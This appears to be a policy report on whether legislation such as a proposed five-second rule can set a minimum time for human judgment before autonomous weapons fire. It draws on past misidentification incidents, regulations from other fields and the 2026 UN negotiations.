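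There is little direct evidence about how often people fail to veto. In the drone experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave three of the 12 participants a system that acted by itself unless they objected. They wrote in their summary that this system performed best on several measures but led to more attacks on friendly targets. Their detailed results don't support the claim about friendly targets. There were only eight wrong attacks in the whole experiment, the differences between systems weren't statistically significant, and people who did everything by hand also made relatively many of these mistakes. The experiment was too small to show whether vetoing is more dangerous than approving.

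*Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) recommends active consent over vetoes because it keeps operators engaged, but makes an exception when there is almost no time. This compromise is sensible, and the earlier finding that pilots understood more when they approved each change gives it some support. But the exception covers the engagements that worry people most. With 2 s left, an operator can either approve without being able to weigh the evidence or issue a veto that will probably come too late.

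### Extra seconds without extra evidence

Participants in the face-matching experiment had unlimited time to give their final answers, but the photos had disappeared by then. They could rely only on their memory of the photos, their first answer and the system's verdict, so extra time could not give them any new information about the faces.

A weapon operator is in a worse position if the screen shows only a symbol and a recommendation. The operator cannot tell a right recommendation from a wrong one that looks the same, so the discrimination score stays at 0 whether the review lasts 2 seconds or 60. Displaying a confidence score can help the operator reject doubtful cases, but the machine could reject those itself, and the score does not help the operator catch errors to which the machine assigns high confidence.

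More data on the screen helps only if some of it could show that the machine is wrong. The Patriot computer had already used the Tornado's missing IFF reply, so it gave the crew no independent check. A civil flight schedule or a radio reply can provide one because neither comes from the machine's own radar or software.

The need for outside evidence also weakens a common argument for automation, that faster machines give people more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues examine how this argument applies to nuclear warning systems, where a missile typically arrives in less than 30 minutes. AI might detect a launch sooner, but officials would then have to check that the detection was real, which could use up the time gained. The problem is worse if they can't see how the AI reached its conclusion.

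A ship's crew faces the same trade-off over seconds. Suppose a machine identifies a contact in 1 s, while an operator would need 13 s to read the screen and give the order. A crew that accepts the machine's answer saves 12 s, but one that verifies it still has to read the track and look for outside evidence, which takes 26 to 83 s by the earlier estimate. The machine saves the verifying crew time only if it also finds some of that evidence or warns them early enough to find it themselves.

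## Whether a rule can set a minimum number of seconds

A legislature could forbid a weapon to fire until a set number of seconds has passed since the machine recommended the attack. The case for such a time floor rests on three premises:

1. Lethal force requires human judgment.
2. Someone has to exercise that judgment about the particular target, after the target appears.
3. This takes at least T seconds.

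If all three are true, an attack that leaves a person less than T seconds can't involve the required judgment, so the law should bar it or demand special authority for it. The argument doesn't show that an operator who has T seconds will spend them judging.

The third premise also depends on an unstated choice of T, because T differs between people and tasks. In the earlier invented example of takeover times, with a median of 3 s, a 5-second rule would give about 80 percent of people enough time, and a 12-second rule would give 99 percent enough. A minimum based on the fastest operators never blocks a real judgment but lets most reflexive confirmations through. A minimum based on the slowest also blocks attacks that many operators could have judged well.

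Few governments openly reject the first premise. Russia opposes new restrictions on autonomous weapons, but its delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for complying with the laws of war, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The premise is weakest for guns and interceptors that destroy rockets in flight, since nobody is inside the target. The other two premises are more disputed.

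### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. A commander could waive the requirement if the mission demanded it, but Congress would have to be notified. ARI compares this notice requirement to existing rules for notifying Congress of covert action and cyber operations. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt.

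ARI defends the number in a shorter article, *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. It opens with an imagined intelligence officer on a destroyer whose console recommends, with 94 percent confidence, attacking a small, fast boat. She has time to read the score but not to ask whether the radio signal the machine detected comes from the boat in the satellite image, and she approves the attack.

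Five seconds wouldn't let her ask a colleague either, because a ten-word question and a ten-word answer take 10 to 19 s by the earlier estimate. Noticing a contact and reading its course, speed and height takes 6 to 12 s, so an officer who first saw the boat when the recommendation appeared would still be reading when the five seconds ended. Five seconds might be enough for an officer who had watched the boat for several minutes and only had to make the final choice.

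ARI accepts that a minimum would put US forces at a disadvantage against an enemy whose weapons fire at machine speed. But it argues that US forces already live with delays, such as slow data links, and that even Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors "low single-digit seconds". This argument is only partly convincing. A slow data link doesn't give anyone time to think, so the five seconds would add to the delay. And if ARI is right about Aegis and Patriot, a five-second rule would require longer windows or an exemption for both.

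How much a minimum delay matters depends mostly on how fast the target moves. A five-second delay would rarely matter against a boat at 20 m/s, which covers 100 m in that time, but an aircraft at 250 m/s covers 1.25 km and a missile at 900 m/s covers 4.5 km.

### Where the 3, 7 and 10 seconds come from

ARI places five seconds between two limits. Below about 3 s, it argues, people can't build even minimal situation awareness, and beyond about 7 s extra time helps less and less. Both figures come from research on drivers, and ARI cites the experiment in which Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people clips of highway traffic.

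In that experiment, people stopped getting better at counting the cars at 7 s, but they kept improving at placing them until 12 s and at judging their speeds until at least 20 s. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general limit of 7 s.

The 3 s limit has somewhat better support, because clips longer than that didn't help people much with hazards in the later experiment on emergency choices. But people still chose wrongly in 20 to 25 percent of the scenes that contained a hazard, so a legislator who adopted the 3 s limit would also be accepting that error rate.

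The more basic problem with the upper limit is that ARI bases it on delays in position updates, not in decisions. ARI says that such delays, at about ten seconds, made identification in combat significantly less effective, and treats this as the point where further waiting becomes harmful. For this, its longer paper cites a 2011 Canadian report by David Bryant and David Smith on aids for telling friend from enemy, including displays that show where friendly forces are. If such a display is ten seconds out of date, a soldier running at 3 m/s is 30 m from the position on the screen, and a vehicle driving at 15 m/s is 150 m away.

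So the ten seconds is the age of the information, not the time someone spent thinking. An operator who thinks for ten seconds while watching a display that keeps updating ends up with newer information. The disadvantage of waiting depends on the target's speed and the weapon's range. In this report's first example, a crew could spend about a minute on the slow missile and still intercept it.

ARI also cites Hawley for the claim that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide, but the British inquiry reported about a minute. The inquiry's figure weakens the example, because a crew with about twelve times the proposed minimum still fired on a friendly aircraft.

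ARI also argues that an operator can't take in a recommendation and override it in time when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, which would make its own proposed minimum of five seconds too short. It answers that five seconds is at the bottom of the range in which judgment is possible, and that time is "a necessary but insufficient condition". Operators would also need training, displays that show why the machine made its recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The proposal wouldn't stop a commander from requiring more than five seconds where civilians are nearby or the target is ambiguous.

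The reply is logically sound. States require a driving license even though having one doesn't make someone a careful driver. But a necessary condition is worth enacting only if some attacks would otherwise fail to meet it, and neither paper identifies a real engagement in which an operator had less than five seconds.

### Which mistakes a floor would have stopped

ARI would apply the minimum to lethal decisions about people and "platforms", meaning vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exempt weapons that intercept incoming munitions, such as guns that shoot down mortar shells and Trophy, which protects armored vehicles from rockets and missiles. This division gives a discouraging result when applied to the five mistaken engagements discussed earlier.

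| Engagement | What the crew took the contact for | Effect of a five-second floor |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Attacking fighter | Applies, but the captain had 220 s |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Exempt, and the crew had about 60 s |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Exempt |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Cruise missile | Exempt, and the operator had about 10 s by Iran's account |
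| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Cruise missiles | Exempt |

In four of the five cases, the crew would have been exempt because it had misidentified an aircraft as a missile. The exemption depends on the identification, which the extra seconds are supposed to help the crew check. Congress could avoid this problem by exempting particular weapons instead of particular targets. Trophy can't reach an airliner at cruising height, so exempting it wouldn't endanger airliners. Patriot would have to meet the minimum or obtain a waiver, even when its computer classified the target as a ballistic missile.

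A law would also have to specify what happens when the five seconds end. ARI wants a person's approval to become the normal requirement, but a delay alone doesn't guarantee this. A weapon that fired after five seconds unless somebody objected would also leave five seconds between recommendation and attack. In the earlier invented comparison, 18 percent of wrong attacks went ahead when the machine waited for approval and 58 percent when it didn't.

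A minimum time is also difficult to apply when a machine recommends several attacks at once. If it recommends twelve and all the countdowns run together, every attack becomes lawful after five seconds, although the operator has had an average of only 0.4 s for each. If the law instead required five seconds of one person's attention for each target, the twelfth attack would have to wait a minute. A saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles than the defenders can handle one at a time, would then quickly force the commander to use the waiver.

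### Judging before the target appears

Opponents of the second premise want people to judge earlier, when they have hours. A commander can consult lawyers, maps and flight schedules while deciding what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Turkey took this position on the last day of the UN expert group's talks in September 2026. According to a UN transcript, its delegate said the group's text does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In Turkey's view, the text also permits autonomous functions within limits a person authorized beforehand.

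Such limits can reduce mistakes considerably. Suppose that r civilian aircraft an hour cross the area a weapon covers, that the weapon operates by itself for t hours, and that the machine mistakes a share p of those aircraft for attackers. Then:

expected mistaken attacks = r × t × p

Let r be 6 and p be 1 in 1,000. If the crew leaves the weapon in automatic mode for a day, 144 aircraft pass and the chance of at least one mistaken attack is about 13 percent. If the crew decides the night before to switch it on only for the 20 minutes when an attack is likely, two aircraft pass and the chance is 0.2 percent. An operator who reviewed every recommendation all day and caught 80 percent of the errors would reduce the 13 percent to about 3 percent, so in this example the earlier decision lowers the risk more than careful review does.

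But the commander has to know roughly what r and p are, and both can change. An airline may reroute its flights, or an enemy may start to imitate them. The rules that the Patriot computer used to recognize anti-radiation missiles in 2003 were a poor judgment made in advance, because they were too broad for Iraq. Once the rules were in the computer, nobody had to ask whether they suited the aircraft on the screen.

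Critics of advance judgment, such as Article 36 and Bode and Watts, insist on a second look at each target once it has appeared. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which Turkey and the United States are not parties, gives them some support. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, which protects people only if someone is in a position to notice. A defender of advance judgment could answer that one person can watch an area for signs of trouble without approving every shot.

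The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) offered a partial compromise in a working paper for the same talks. It recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Judging a target in advance works better for these objects, because a tank is still a military target an hour later, while a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds. But the restriction wouldn't have saved flight 655 or the Tornado, because the crews that fired mistook them for a fighter and an anti-radiation missile, which are military by nature.

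Limits set in advance reduce how often a machine meets something it will misidentify, but they can't show that it has misidentified a particular contact. To catch that error, someone needs new evidence and enough time to use it. The second premise is therefore persuasive where the operator could get such evidence, but requiring a decision after the target appears adds little if the operator would see only the machine's symbol and recommendation.

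### Time rules for drivers, pilots and reactor operators

Regulators in other fields have set time limits for people who work with machines. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer themselves within a motorway lane. When such a car signals the driver to take over and the driver doesn't respond, it must wait at least 10 s before it begins to slow down and stop, unless something serious has failed. In the motorway experiment described earlier, one driver took 25.7 s, so 10 s won't be enough for everybody. A late response is tolerable here because the car keeps driving during the wait and then stops, which is usually safer than continuing without a driver.

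Airline pilots work under a maximum response time rather than a minimum. When an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, international procedures give the pilot 5 s to begin, or 2.5 s if the system later strengthens or reverses the instruction. Pilots should follow the instruction even if an air traffic controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew followed its system and the other followed the controller.

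Pilots' expected response to a collision warning is close to reflexive confirmation, and regulators chose it deliberately. A false warning usually leads to a brief, unnecessary climb, while hesitation after a true one can kill everyone on board. The system also tends to alert the crew to the other aircraft before giving an instruction, so the instruction rarely comes as a complete surprise. A mistaken missile launch does far more harm than an unnecessary climb, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to decisions to fire.

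The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets the minimum time that designers of nuclear plants must allow before a safety analysis may assume that an operator has acted. Its 1994 edition provides 5 to 20 minutes for diagnosing the problem, with longer times for rarer accidents, and adds time for working the controls. If the plant would be in danger sooner, the designers have to automate the action.

| Rule | Time | If a person can't act in time |
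|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | At least 10 s before the car starts to stop | The car stops by itself |
| Collision-avoidance instructions | At most 5 s, then 2.5 s | The risk of collision rises |
| ANSI/ANS-58.8 | 5 to 20 min for diagnosis | Designers automate the action |
| ARI's proposal | At least 5 s before the weapon may fire | The weapon holds fire, unless exempt or under a waiver |

The nuclear standard and the weapons proposal both assume that people need a minimum time, but they disagree about what should happen when there isn't enough. Nuclear designers let the machine act without a person, because shutting down a reactor is nearly always safe. ARI would stop the machine from firing, since a missile can't be recalled after it hits. It would let the machine fire without a person only against incoming munitions, where holding fire may be fatal.

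The car regulation and the nuclear standard can each use a single table of numbers because engineers know what should happen if the person responds late. A weapon has no such fallback when a contact may be an airliner or an attacker.

### A number or a test

Congress could instead require crews to show that they catch a machine's mistakes. In drills with planted errors, a crew would have to reject a set share of the wrong recommendations while accepting nearly all the right ones. Each drill would give the crew only as much time as it would have in a real engagement.

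The crew's own performance would then determine T. Suppose a crew catches 30 percent of planted errors with 5 s for each recommendation, 55 percent with 10 s and 85 percent with 20 s. If the standard is 80 percent, the crew needs about 20 s, and its commander shouldn't count its approval as a safeguard when it has less time. Another crew with a better display might meet the standard in 10 s. A third might never meet it, however long the minimum, because its screen shows nothing that could contradict the machine.

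To be 95 percent confident that a crew catches at least 80 percent of errors, instructors have to plant 14 errors and see the crew catch them all, or plant 22 and see it miss no more than one. But a crew that really catches 90 percent would catch all 14 only about 23 percent of the time, so a fair test has to be longer. The crew must also show that it doesn't reject everything. If it accepts 59 correct recommendations in a row, instructors can be 95 percent confident that it rejects no more than 5 percent of correct recommendations.

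If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, it would take about 14,000 recommendations to produce 14 natural errors. Instructors therefore have to plant errors more often than they really occur, and should spread them over months of routine training so that crews don't come to expect them. The planted errors can't include deceptions that the enemy has not yet invented.

A fixed minimum has practical advantages. Engineers can build it into the software, inspectors can check it in a log, and Congress doesn't have to decide which errors count. It would also prevent the crudest abuse, such as approving a batch of targets with a single click. But officials may treat meeting the minimum as proof of judgment, and mistake a log full of five-second approvals for a record of careful work.

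Regulators can also combine a fixed minimum with a test of the crew. If a nuclear plant in the United States is to rely on an operator's action, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance is to show with crews in a simulator that the time available exceeds the time required. A weapons rule could similarly set a short minimum time for everyone and a longer one for any crew that needs more time to pass. ARI's proposal could include this approach. It would require certification before the government buys a weapon's software, with a document listing known failures and unsuitable uses. As described, the certification would test the machine and its documentation, so Congress would have to add a test of the people who approve the machine's recommendations.

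### What Directive 3000.09 and the UN texts require

US policy sets no minimum time. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its main provision about time concerns how long a weapon operates. The weapon must complete its engagements within a period and area that match what the commander and operator intended, or else stop or get further input. The directive also exempts some weapons from its special senior review, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", neither of which it defines in seconds.

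ARI complains that an operator who merely scanned the recommendation would satisfy this policy, as would a system that needs no approval at all. That is a fair reading of the phrase, although the directive also requires testing, training and understandable displays. The vagueness has a purpose, because the phrase has to cover both a torpedo that runs for many minutes and a gun that defends a ship in the last few seconds of an attack.

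The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's expert group concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds the number of engagements to that list. Under this draft, states should also be able to deactivate the weapons "in a timely manner" and should reduce automation bias as far as possible. The draft gives no number of seconds, and all its limits on duration apply to the whole operation.

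The draft's definition also excluded most of the problem this report examines. It covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A weapon that waits for an operator's click would fall outside the definition, even if the operator always clicked within a second.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026 (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Shortly before that, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the new definition depends on what a system can do, according to the United Nations transcript. On that reading, Patriot should fall under the definition even when its crew uses the semi-automatic mode, because it can also fire by itself. A weapon that can't fire without approval would still fall outside it.

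The chair also distinguished choosing targets from describing them, which bears on judgments made in advance. People who pick out a particular enemy formation have chosen a specific group of targets, but if they only name a category and the system picks objects within it, the system still counts as autonomous. The definition doesn't ban either practice.

The chair presented the final report a week later. According to the United Nations, he listed a requirement of control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, and rules on responsibility. He did not mention a minimum decision time. Austria said that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself what form human control should take.

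One of the deleted paragraphs shows how hard it would be to agree on a number. It was an instruction to states not to make or transfer autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. He removed the paragraph. If states couldn't agree on "shall" or "should" for weapons that are already unlawful, they are unlikely to agree soon on a figure for T.

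### The November 2026 Review Conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules. When the conference ended on 21 November, the members had agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but had not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

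Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m., the draft text still proposed to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold's account was published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News describes the same outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement while acknowledging that people could see the glass as half empty.

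The instrument's legal status is still undecided. The convention works by consensus, so any member could block a minimum number of seconds. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them elsewhere. Congress could adopt ARI's minimum without waiting for the convention, but the minimum would bind only US forces.
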